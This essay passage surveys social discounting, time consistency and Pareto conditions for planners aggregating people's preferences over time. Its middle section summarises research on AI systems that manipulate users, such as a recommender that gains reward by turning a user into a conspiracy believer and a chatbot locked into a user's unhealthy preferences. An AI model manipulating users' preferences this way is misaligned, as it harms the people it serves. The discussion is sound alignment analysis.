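The same numbers illustrate Millner and Heal's objection that the experiment tested stationarity, not time consistency. If the planner chooses again after one period, its options are 105 immediately or 160 a period later. With the third member left out, a planner that still weighted the other two equally would compare 210 with 176 and take the 105, abandoning its earlier plan. A planner whose weights had shrunk to 0.2 and 0.9 would compare 115.5 with 136 and wait for the 160, as planned. Both planners would have given the same answers in Jackson and Yariv's experiment, so the 75% could include people of either kind.

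In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013) put 60 people in Rennes into groups of five, which met three times at four-week intervals and decided afresh each time by the same procedure. Each group stated how much money at an earlier date was as good as €500 four or eight weeks later, with the money shared equally among its members. Members saw one another's answers in four straw polls before a final vote, in which the median answer was binding.

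The groups hardly ever changed their minds. The average ratio between a group's answers to the same question in successive sessions was 0.993 in one comparison and 0.991 in the other. A ratio of 1 means no change. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues also simulated a planner that combined the members' private answers without discussion. Its ratios were 1.008 and 0.961, and the second was a statistically significant violation of time consistency.

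The groups were consistent mainly because they were patient, and a group that does not discount at all has no reason to reverse its choices. Ten of the twelve usually refused to take less than the full €500 in order to be paid earlier, although only 30% of individuals did so when answering for themselves. Discussion seems to have brought the members close to a common discount factor, which is exactly the case in which the theorems allow a planner to be consistent without a dictator. But the delays were only weeks long and the French treasury guaranteed the payments, so we can learn little from the experiment about citizens who disagree over the next century.

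### Commitment for a while

Pitis looks for a middle way between keeping the first plan forever and deciding afresh at every step. He starts from the fact that a discounting planner cares very little about the distant future and so loses little by giving up control of it. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for thirty steps is worth more than working forever, whatever happens after those steps.

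His first proposal is N-step commitment. The planner follows the time-consistent weights for N steps, then resets them to their starting values and makes a new plan. In the example, it plays on the first of every N steps and works on the others. We can calculate what the resulting sequence is worth to the planner on the first day.

| Steps between resets | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
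| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| Never reset | 3.20 |

A fairly short commitment recovers most of the loss. With nine or more steps between resets, the sequence does better than working forever, which is the best a planner without memory can do. But as Pitis points out, each stretch of N steps still has its own first-period dictator. Commitments also end abruptly, so a promise to Bob that would be safe if it fell due on the last step before a reset may be worthless if it falls due one step later. Anyone who knows the schedule can exploit it, for example by saving little before a reset that will redistribute savings. The planner that took a fifth of Bertha's savings and gave them to Ada is the case where N is ten years.

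The second proposal, historical discounting, lets the old weights fade gradually. At each step, the planner calculates

y_i(next) = η × y_i × γ_i/γ_Σ + (1 − η) × w_i

where y_i is the current weight on person i, γ_i is that person's discount factor, γ_Σ is the planner's own factor, and w_i is the weight that a planner starting afresh would use. The number η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 we get the time-consistent weights back, and at η = 0 the planner decides afresh at every step. In between, it takes a moving average in which earlier planners count for less and less but never quite drop out.

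If the preferences in the work-and-play example stay fixed, any η above about 0.9 makes the planner play once and then work forever. With η = 0.95 and γ_Σ = 0.9, for instance, the weights after one step are 0.58 on play and 1 on work, so playing again would add 0.29 and working would add 0.30.

Pitis also tries a case where preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the person gradually loses interest in constant play and comes to value an occasional day off. The new objective gives 0.5 for playing after a long enough stretch without play, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows what the planner does for different values of η, and what its choices are worth by the standards of the first step.

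| η | What the planner does | Value to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
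| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

The last column measures success only by the first planner's preferences, so full control by that planner must score highest. By that measure, η = 0.90 looks like a good compromise, because the first planner gets 97% of what it could have had and the person starts taking days off after fifteen steps. By the new preferences, however, a day off every ten steps is worth up to 3.31, while working for ever is worth 3.00. With η = 0.98 the person waits fifty steps for the first of these days off, and with η = 1 the person never gets one.

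Historical discounting also stops the impatient from losing all influence. Suppose two families have discount rates of 1% and 3% a year, equal starting weights and η = 0.99. The impatient family's share settles at about 25% if the planner's own discount factor, γ_Σ, matches the patient family's, and at about 34% if γ_Σ is 1. Under the time-consistent rule, the share would fall below 2% after two centuries and keep falling. The choice of γ_Σ therefore affects the impatient family's share here, although it had no effect on what a fully consistent planner did.

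Pitis describes historical discounting as Pareto efficient, which is true of his example but not in general when people have separate shares. A unit of welfare in 200 years is worth 0.0025 units now to the impatient family today and 0.135 to the patient family. Both would therefore agree to a trade in which the impatient family gives up a unit then for 0.01 units now from the patient family. A planner that restores the impatient family's weight will undo this trade, as will any planner with fixed weights, even though both families want it today. Supporters of fresh decisions can reply that the people who would give up welfare in 200 years never agreed to the trade, but this reply means accepting that the planner sometimes overrides everyone alive today.

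### Preferences that the planner changes

Deferring to people's current preferences is most attractive when those preferences have changed for reasons unconnected with the planner. But an AI system that talks to its users every day may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this case with an extended Markov decision process. It includes the state of the world and a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both θ and the world.

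Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob wants the system never to show them, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways of scoring the system, and each has a counterpart in the dispute over time consistency.

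Suppose first that the system scores every step by Bob's preferences at that step, as a recommender system roughly does when it maximises clicks over time. Showing Bob the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he still objects, and each later one scores 100 because by then he approves. The total over ten steps is 800, so the system does best by turning him into a believer. The same is true for any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues find that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always gives such a system an incentive to influence people, but shortening the horizon can create other incentives to do so.

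Suppose the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it is a first-period dictatorship within one person's life. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would later have questioned them.

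A planner that decides afresh avoids the first of these problems. At each step it applies Bob's current preferences to the whole future, so while he is in his natural state it has no reason to change him. The system that scored 800 changed him because it counted the approval he would later give. But if Bob is already a believer, or if something else turns him into one, a planner that decides afresh will show him conspiracy theories for as long as he wants them. The planner would stop if he changed his mind, whereas a system that scores by his initial preferences would not.

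Recording θ as part of the state makes the problem easier to compute but, as Carroll and colleagues note, does not settle whose standards should apply. They also observe that we may judge the same numbers differently when the story behind them is different. If Bob hated exercise until he took it up and then loved it, many people would approve of the influence that got him to start. So the right answer can depend on facts that the formal model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. All eight either permit influence that seems undesirable or are so cautious that the system may end up doing nothing in many situations.

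*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. A designer who chooses new weights in each period therefore also needs a record of how users' preferences came to change.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, look at influence in the opposite direction, where an assistant holds its users back. They represent a person's values as a point V that moves towards E, the values that work best in current conditions. The assistant keeps a model M of the person's values, which it updates as a moving average:

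M(next) = (1 − λ)M + λV

The assistant in turn pulls the person's values towards M with strength α. Since M is built from the person's past values, a slow assistant pulls its users back towards values they used to hold.

We can work out the effect if we leave out randomness and the influence of other people. Suppose that in each step E moves a distance v and the person closes a fraction w of the gap between V and E. Once E, V and M all move at the same speed, M trails V by v/λ, and V trails E by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, V trails E by 0.1 if the person has no assistant. An assistant of strength α = 0.2 widens this gap to 0.5 if it updates slowly (λ = 0.05), but only to 0.14 if it updates quickly (λ = 0.5).

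People in this model use the assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not their shared values suit the circumstances, so they have no reason to notice that they and the assistant are both falling behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. But their evidence comes from equations and simulations rather than real users. The model also assumes a best set of values for each moment and counts any distance from it as a loss, although they acknowledge that resisting a change in society can sometimes be a moral necessity.

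Fast updating also has a drawback that this model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant with a high λ will soon give in, making her original request pointless. One with a low λ may still be refusing years after she has thought it over and sensibly changed her mind. No single value of λ suits both cases, because λ discounts a preference by how long ago she held it, not by whether she had good reasons for giving it up.

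## The case for limiting the Pareto condition

A planner can follow every unanimous preference at each decision if it shifts its weights over time, which gives up time invariance, or resets them, which gives up time consistency. A third option is to keep one stationary discounted sum and sometimes refuse what everyone wants. This is easier to defend when people want the same thing for opposed reasons.

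### A loan or a bet

Suppose a project lowers A's welfare by 1 unit now and raises it by 2 units one period later. It raises B's welfare by 1 unit now and lowers it by 2 units one period later. A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.1.

| | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Project for A | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Project for B | −0.8 | +0.8 |

A and B each value the project at +0.8 using their own discount factors. But a planner that weights them equally and applies any common discount factor γ to both values the project at (−1 + 2γ) + (1 − 2γ) = 0. If the project also costs A an administrative fee of 0.1 now, the planner rejects it even though A and B both still want it.

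On one reading this is a loan, and the planner is wrong to refuse it. A and B agree about all the facts and gain from the deal because their preferences differ, just as two people can gain by swapping an apple for a pear. A difference in taste doesn't make that swap suspect. If B repays the loan himself and knows what he is agreeing to, it is hard to see whose interests the refusal protects.

On the other reading, the project is a bet. Suppose neither A nor B is impatient, but A thinks a later period has a 90% chance of arriving and B thinks it has a 10% chance. If the true probability is p, A's expected gain is 2p − 1 and B's is 1 − 2p, so whatever one gains the other loses. They agree on the project only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

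In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that a planner need not follow agreement of this second kind. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they value. Mongin holds that a planner who ranks options on other people's behalf needs reasons for the ranking, and can get them only from those people's own reasons. Here the reasons contradict each other, so the unanimous preference carries no weight, though this doesn't mean the planner should reject the bridge.

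Suppose one person gives an event a probability of 0.9 and wants outcome c, while another gives it 0.1 and wants outcome c′. Each thinks that an option leading to c if the event happens and to c′ if it doesn't has a 90% chance of producing the outcome they want. But if we use the average probability of 0.5, an option with the outcomes swapped is just as good for both. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of subjective probability, this kind of spurious agreement is possible whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

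Defenders of the loan can reply that the people in the bridge example make contradictory predictions, whereas A and B each describe only their own lives. Mongin thinks that spurious unanimity can occur even without uncertainty. But he also distinguishes the Pareto condition from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a people's decisions should stand because the people made them. A planner could similarly honour a contract between A and B because they agreed to it, without treating their preferences as proof that it is good for them.

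### Taste, belief or ethical view

The verdict on the project depends largely on what a discount factor is. If it is a taste, the loan reading is natural, but Mongin points out that tastes alone have little moral force, since someone may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him overall. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, add that people do not simply choose how patient to be. They cite research linking patience to parents' choices and to social and economic status, and conclude that society as a whole should take responsibility for the rate at which it discounts.

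This matters if B's factor is 0.1 because he cannot pay this month's rent. The project is then something like a payday loan, and his agreement reflects his poverty more than his values. But rejecting the project would still leave him unable to pay the rent, so the planner should probably help him directly if it can. If it can't, protecting him from the loan may only make his situation worse.

If the discount factor is a belief about survival, the planner can use its own best estimate for everyone. Mongin considers requiring the planner to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. But he also gives an example in which people agree on a probability and the planner should still conclude the opposite. An urn holds many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each privately draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Both then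 report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so the planner can infer that the number is two, which is even. A planner that averages people's estimates of disaster could go wrong in the same way if each estimate reflects private evidence.

A discount factor may also be an ethical view about how much the planner should care about later people. Two such views can contradict each other as beliefs do, but neither a disaster nor long survival would show which was right. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that we can't prove a subjective probability wrong either, only a particular bet, so discount factors and beliefs are more alike than they seem. They think how far people are responsible for their own discount rates is ultimately an ideological question.

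The full Pareto condition therefore seems most convincing when A and B make a short-term trade within their own lifetimes, and much less convincing when B's grandchildren will repay the loan.

### Asking later generations

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) proposes a condition that gives B's grandchildren a say. Intergenerational Pareto constrains the planner only when everyone in the present generation and every later generation prefers one stream to another, in which case the planner must prefer it too. In the paper's model, each person lives for one period, cares about later periods but not earlier ones, and has a child with the same utility function and way of discounting. If we apply this to the project, B's child loses 2 units and gets nothing in return, so the agreement is no longer unanimous.

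Every loan has an objector when repayment is due, because a debtor who doesn't care about the past never wants to repay. The condition therefore never requires a planner to allow a loan. This is reasonable for debts one generation leaves to the next, but rather odd for a debt the borrower himself will repay next year.

The later generations also allow a planner to have a constant discount factor without following one person's preferences. For example, if everyone in Alice's family has a discount factor of 0.5, the planner can have a factor of 0.9 by giving the first generation a weight of 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0.36.

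| Generation | Weight | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.36 | – | – | 0.36 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The totals are the powers of 0.9, as intended. The planner could not reach a factor of 0.4 this way, because the second generation would need a weight of −0.1. A planner that serves only Alice's family must therefore be more patient than the family.

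With several families, the answer depends on whether they want the same things. Feng and Ke prove that if everyone has a constant discount factor and the same utility function within a period, the planner only needs a discount factor above that of the least patient person to satisfy intergenerational Pareto and give everyone in every generation a positive weight. If Alice's factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, the planner can use 0.7.

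However, that weight can be tiny. The present Bob multiplies welfare in period 99 by 0.9⁹⁹, while the planner multiplies it by only 0.7⁹⁹ in total, so the planner can give Bob a weight of at most (0.7/0.9)⁹⁹, or about 0.00000000002. The theorem ensures that the planner gives Bob some weight, but nobody in his position would feel represented by one this small.

If people's utility functions differ enough that no one's is a combination of the others', and the horizon is long enough, the planner has to be more patient than the most patient person. Suppose that only Bob's family cares about an orchard, and that replanting it costs the family 1 unit now and brings 1.2 a period later. The present Bob, with a discount factor of 0.9, values this at −1 + 1.08 = 0.08, his child wants the fruit, and Alice's family is indifferent in every generation. A planner with a discount factor of 0.7 values it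 at −1 + 0.84 = −0.16, so it rejects the replanting even though nobody opposes it. A very patient planner avoids this problem because, when it saves more than anyone alive would like, the people who receive the savings will favor its choice.

Feng and Ke take this result as support for a discount rate close to zero. But it only sets an upper limit on the rate, and that limit depends on the most patient person alone. If the most patient of a million citizens discounts at 1% a year, 2% is too high and 0.9% may be acceptable. If one citizen then becomes convinced that 0.1% is right, 0.9% is also too high, even though no one else has changed their mind.

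### One person as several voters

Feng and Ke note that the later generations can also stand for one person's future selves. Peitler and Schlag develop this idea in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024). Economists usually measure the lifetime welfare of someone with a constant discount factor by her valuation at the start, since she never wants to abandon her plan. Peitler and Schlag object that her later selves may agree with the rest of the plan and still regret what she did earlier.

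Suppose her discount factor is 0.9, so at the start she is indifferent between 0.9 units of welfare immediately and 1 unit a period later. If her second self does not care about past pleasures, that self prefers the later unit, and her other selves are indifferent. One of the stronger Pareto conditions, applied to the selves, then requires the planner to choose the later unit. The valuation made at the start ranks the two options equally, so it violates this condition.

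Peitler and Schlag's planner scores the available plans for each self, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and adds the scores. They derive this rule by relaxing one of Arrow's assumptions, so that the ranking of two options may depend on what else is available. Suppose someone has savings to spend over three periods and earns no interest on them. Welfare is the square root of spending, and the discount factor is again 0.9. We can compare her own plan with the one that has the highest total score.

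| Share of savings spent in | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her plan at the start | 41% | 33% | 27% |
| Plan with the highest total score | 6% | 25% | 69% |

The last period counts for more than period 0 because all three selves care about it, while only the first cares about period 0. Feng and Ke's planner could choose its weights on later generations to produce a constant discount factor. Peitler and Schlag treat the selves alike, which fixes the weights, so the sum favours later periods over earlier ones.

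It is a strange result for someone who made a plan and would have kept to it at every date. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that the result depends on the selves' indifference to the past, and leave open whether that indifference is plausible. Their second self gets nothing from a holiday taken in period 0, whereas most people are glad of their past holidays. The designer must also decide how many selves a life contains, and there is no obvious answer.

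### Trying everyone's rate

Hayashi and Lombardi consider only the present members of society but require stronger agreement among them. Under consensus Pareto, the planner has to prefer one stream to another only if the first is better for each person at every member's discount factor. For A and B's project, all four entries in the first table would have to be positive. Two are negative, so the planner may reject the project.

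They assume that the planner values streams by a discounted sum, that everyone has a different discount factor, and that their tastes within a period are sufficiently diverse. They prove that a planner satisfies consensus Pareto exactly when its utility function is a weighted average of everyone's and its discount factor belongs to one member, so the planner can compromise on tastes but not on patience. Under the stronger, full Pareto condition, the utility function and the discount factor would have to come from the same person.

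The reason is the one that made Jackson and Yariv's couple present-biased: an average of different discount factors doesn't stay constant over time.

A planner with a compromise factor of 0.7 refused the three-period change that Alice and Bob both wanted. That refusal violates consensus Pareto, because both of them get the same stream and it is worth having at either person's factor. But Alice and Bob want the change for opposite reasons. Consensus Pareto excludes the agreement between A and B but enforces this one, which looks at least as spurious. Under intergenerational Pareto the planner could refuse, because both families object in period 1, when they face the large loss in the middle of the change.

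The theorem doesn't determine whose discount factor to use. Hayashi and Lombardi add two axioms: anonymity, which makes people's names irrelevant, and continuity, which prevents a small change in someone's preferences from causing a jump in the planner's. The planner must then weight everyone's utility equally and choose the discount factor by a generalized median. For n people, the planner adds n − 1 numbers, each either 0 or 1, to the list of their factors and takes the median. If three people have factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, adding a 0 and a 1 selects 0.8. Adding two 0s selects 0.5, and adding two 1s selects 0.9.

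One advantage of the ordinary median over an average is that the most patient person can't move it by claiming to be even more patient. In a household of two, though, there is only one extra number to add, so the planner must always follow the less patient spouse or always follow the more patient one, which doesn't feel like much of a compromise.

If discount rates are ethical views, the planner could take its list of discount rates from experts rather than from the people it serves. Martin Weitzman surveyed economists in 2001 on the rate for long-term projects. Their average answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%, according to *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024). In a survey of over 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median was 2%, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable.

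These rates apply to costs and benefits in money, which economists discount partly because they expect later people to be richer. For welfare, the median rate in Drupp and colleagues' survey was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. The weight given to the future halves every 18 years at a rate of 3.96%, every 35 years at 2% and every 139 years at 0.5%.

The choice of rule matters just as much. If we treat those experts as the society, the ordinary median gives 0.5%. Feng and Ke's result for people with different tastes would require a planner more patient than the experts who answered zero, which means counting later welfare for more than present welfare.

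Frikk Nesje and colleagues surveyed philosophers as well, and reported in 2023 that philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths, but for different reasons. By Mongin's standard, a planner should examine those reasons before relying on the agreement.

### Rankings that use many rates

A planner may not need to settle on one discount rate. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique, in a 2018 paper on multiple discount rates, studied three ways of using several at once. In the first, as Hayashi and Lombardi describe it, one stream dominates another if it has a higher discounted sum at every possible discount factor. A change of +1, −1.5 and +1 over three periods passes this test despite the loss, because its discounted sum at factor γ is 1 − 1.5γ + γ², which never falls below about 0.44. But the test leaves most real decisions open. For example, giving up 1 unit now for 2 units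 one period later fails at any factor below 0.5, and the reverse trade fails at any factor above 0.5.

The second rule takes a weighted average over the discount factors, which leads to declining rates. The third judges each stream by whichever factor in a chosen set makes it look worst. Before comparing the values, the planner multiplies each discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1 at every factor. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and doing nothing worth 0, the rule rejects both of these projects:

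| Project | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.9 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 now, gain 1.5 a period later | −0.125 | 0.035 | −0.125 |
| Gain 1 now, lose 1.5 a period later | 0.125 | −0.035 | −0.035 |

This planner is cautious about both saving and borrowing, so it will tend to stay with whatever plan it already has. Dong-Xuan and Bich soften the rule by letting the planner add a penalty to the value at any discount factor it trusts less. If it adds 0.2 to every value at 0.5, the lower value for the first project becomes 0.035, and the planner accepts the project. They prove that such a planner follows an expert panel's unanimous judgment if and only if it excludes every factor that no expert on the panel recommends. However, they acknowledge that the planner can be time inconsistent, so it loses the main advantage of a single discounted sum.

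Antony Millner, whose 2020 work Dong-Xuan and Bich summarise, finds that planners with different ethical theories can disagree on every ethical question about discounting and still agree on the long-run rate if each gives some weight to the others' theories.

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose one planner discounts next period's value by 0.5 and another by 0.9, and each calculates that value by giving 90% weight to its own valuation and 10% to the other's. Their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9 for the first period of delay, and about 0.54 and 0.86 for the second. As the delay grows, both factors approach about 0.82.

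The planners in this model still disagree about how much the distant future matters. The second discounts much less before the discount factors converge, so it gives distant periods about seven times as much weight as the first. Agreeing on the long-run rate therefore helps them compare two projects in the far future, but it does not settle how much they should give up now for either one. It also does not give them a stationary sum, because their discount factors change over time.

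### Giving up expected utility instead

The planner can keep both stationarity and the full Pareto condition in one kind of decision, the choice between time lotteries, in which a single reward arrives at a random date. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, assuming that everyone values the reward itself in the same way and that each person maximises expected discounted utility with their own discount rate. If the planner must also maximise expected discounted utility, it has to copy one person's preferences. If that requirement is dropped, it can meet both conditions without doing so.

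Mu and colleagues' planner converts each lottery into a certain delay that a person would find equally good, and averages these delays across people. Suppose a reward arrives either immediately or after two periods, with equal probability. Alice, whose discount factor is 0.5, finds this as good as a certain delay of 0.68 periods, since 0.5^0.68 is about 0.625, the average of 1 and 0.25. Bob, whose discount factor is 0.9, finds it as good as a certain delay of 0.95 periods. A planner that weights them equally treats the lottery as a delay of 0.81 periods, and their formula gives this planner a discount factor of about 0.83 for certain delays. They prove that every stationary planner that satisfies the Pareto condition takes a weighted average of this kind.

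The drawback is that the planner violates the independence axiom, one of the VNM axioms behind the theorems of Harsanyi and Pitis. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change how the planner ranks them, so a designer can no longer describe its goal as the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards. The result also covers only single rewards, whereas a household must choose between whole streams of rewards.

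## The case for counting all times equally

A welfare discount rate of zero, the most common answer in Drupp and colleagues' survey, follows from temporal neutrality, the view that the date of a benefit does not affect its worth. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that, from an impartial point of view, when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit later compared time with space. Nobody thinks that a harm matters less for every yard between us and the victim, and Parfit saw no better reason to think it matters less for every year.

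A neutral planner ignores only the date of a benefit. It can still give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive, or that goes to someone who is already well off.

Ramsey sounded less strict in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the public one in the paper. If so, he saw no contradiction between discounting one's own future and holding that a planner should not discount anyone's.

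### Overriding people's impatience

Over a finite horizon, a neutral planner adds up the welfare in every cell of the grid. This is a discounted sum in which everyone's discount factor is 1, so it meets all the conditions that Zuber showed to require a common factor. Each person's weight also stays constant over time, because it is multiplied by 1 each period.

But Alice does not have a factor of 1. Suppose the 3 units of savings in the earlier example are hers alone, and that spending one unit in a period gives her 10 and spending two gives her 16. With her factor of 0.5, she would spend two units, then one, then nothing, because she values that plan at 21 and spending one unit in each period at only 17.5. The neutral planner prefers the even plan, which totals 30 rather than 26. If the planner controls her account, it will overrule her about her own money, although nobody else gains or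 loses. It satisfies the Pareto condition only if "better for Alice" means a higher lifetime total, regardless of how she values the plans.

Ramsey's objection to discounting is strongest when discounting harms other people, so a planner could give every life the same initial weight but discount each person's years from birth at that person's own rate. This would respect Alice's impatience without favouring her generation, but it would always favour the young over the old. When Alice is in her third period and her grandchild is in its first, a unit of welfare counts as 0.25 for her and 1 for the grandchild.

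Neutrality between generations can also be very demanding. Zuber and Asheim (2010), in *Justifying Social Discounting*, cite a calculation by the economist James Mirrlees that, without discounting, present generations should save up to half their net income in plausible economic models. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism may require poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for later ones that are far better off. He granted that discounting would reduce these sacrifices, but he thought it had no ethical appeal of its own. According to Zuber and Asheim, most economists have adopted discounting as the lesser of two evils.

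### Endless streams

A planner that counts all times equally over an endless horizon faces the infinite totals that discounting usually removes. Ramsey avoided them by adding up how far each period falls short of the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. His method works only if the economy approaches Bliss fast enough for the shortfalls to have a finite total.

Economists then asked whether any other rule could treat generations equally. Two conditions seem like minimal requirements. Finite anonymity requires that swapping the welfare of any two generations leaves a stream equally good, which implies the same for any reordering of finitely many generations. Strong Pareto requires that a stream gets better whenever some generation gains and none loses.

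A social welfare function gives each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams. *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) describes two results for welfare levels between 0 and 1. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no social welfare function that meets Koopmans's continuity postulate satisfies both conditions, a result he credited to Menahem Yaari. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no social welfare function satisfies both conditions, even without continuity.

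To prove this second theorem, let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has welfare 1 if q_n is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, x⁺(r) gets a higher number than x(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

Now take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. If the extra 1 in x⁺(r) is not among them, we can move it to a generation where x(s) has one of its additional 1s, and by anonymity the value of x⁺(r) stays the same. By Pareto, x(s) then has a higher value than x⁺(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and we get a separate gap for every real number. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. Since there are fewer fractions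 than real numbers, no such function exists.

The theorem does not rule out a complete ranking without numerical values. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, so they are of little use to a planner that has to compute its decisions.

### The alternating streams

Stationarity causes trouble of its own, even for a planner that uses no numbers. Consider

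x = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

Let x be (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and y be (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Each gives welfare of 1 to every other generation, and a neutral planner might well call them equally good. If they are, then by stationarity they must remain equally good when a 0 is put in front of both. But (0, x) is y, and (0, y) is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is x with its first 1 changed to 0. Since x is as good as y, x must also be as good as (0, y). This violates Pareto, because x is better for the first generation and the same for all the others.

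A similar argument rules out ranking y above x. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) reports a 2008 proof by Dutta that a stationary planner who accepts strong Pareto must prefer x to y if it can compare the two at all. This preference is a mild form of impatience that follows without being assumed.

Finite anonymity alone does not require x and y to be equally good, because turning one into the other swaps infinitely many pairs of generations (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). A planner can ignore this reshuffling without violating Pareto. But Demichelis and colleagues show that a stationary planner that ignores a reshuffling must also ignore the same reshuffling delayed by one period, which here swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Performing the first set of swaps on x gives y, and performing the second set on y gives x without its first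 1. Ignoring either set alone is compatible with Pareto, but ignoring both makes x only as good as x without its first 1, which violates Pareto.

For planners that do assign numbers, Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra prove that any continuous social welfare function satisfying stationarity and strong Pareto produces a dictatorship of the present, at least among streams that converge to a limit. This means that a finite stretch at the start determines each preference, whatever happens afterwards, as in Pitis's finite-prefix dictatorship. This happens because a stationary planner that gives some weight to the present has less left for everything after it, and repeating this in every period leaves nothing for the far future.

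For example, a planner that maximizes the discounted sum with a factor of 0.9 prefers a constant welfare of 0.6 per period to a constant 0.5. It still prefers the first stream if, after 23 periods or more, that stream drops to 0 forever and the second rises to 1 forever. With a factor closer to 1, the change has to come later, but for any factor below 1 there is a date after which it doesn't alter the planner's preference.

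Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra also show that stationarity conflicts with finite anonymity even when Pareto is replaced by a much weaker condition, given a very mild form of continuity. The weaker condition says that lowering the first generation's welfare in a constant stream makes the stream worse. They think this result should make us less attached to stationarity. A planner without stationary preferences is not irrational as long as it foresees that later planners may depart from its plans and chooses with that in mind.

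### Comparing running totals

One solution is to compare the streams' running totals instead of giving each stream a single overall value. Under David Gale's catching-up criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, for any fixed amount, however small, its running total eventually stays within that amount of the other's or above it. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's closely related overtaking criterion requires one running total to eventually exceed the other and stay higher.

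On the alternating streams, the running total of x is ahead by 1 after every odd period and level after every even one. The catching-up criterion therefore ranks x higher, as Dutta's result requires. It is stationary and satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it leaves gaps. Compare

(1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …).

The first is ahead by 1 after odd periods and behind by 1 after even ones, so the criterion doesn't rank either above the other or rank them as equal. A planner choosing between two maintenance schedules that repeat forever could easily face such a pair.

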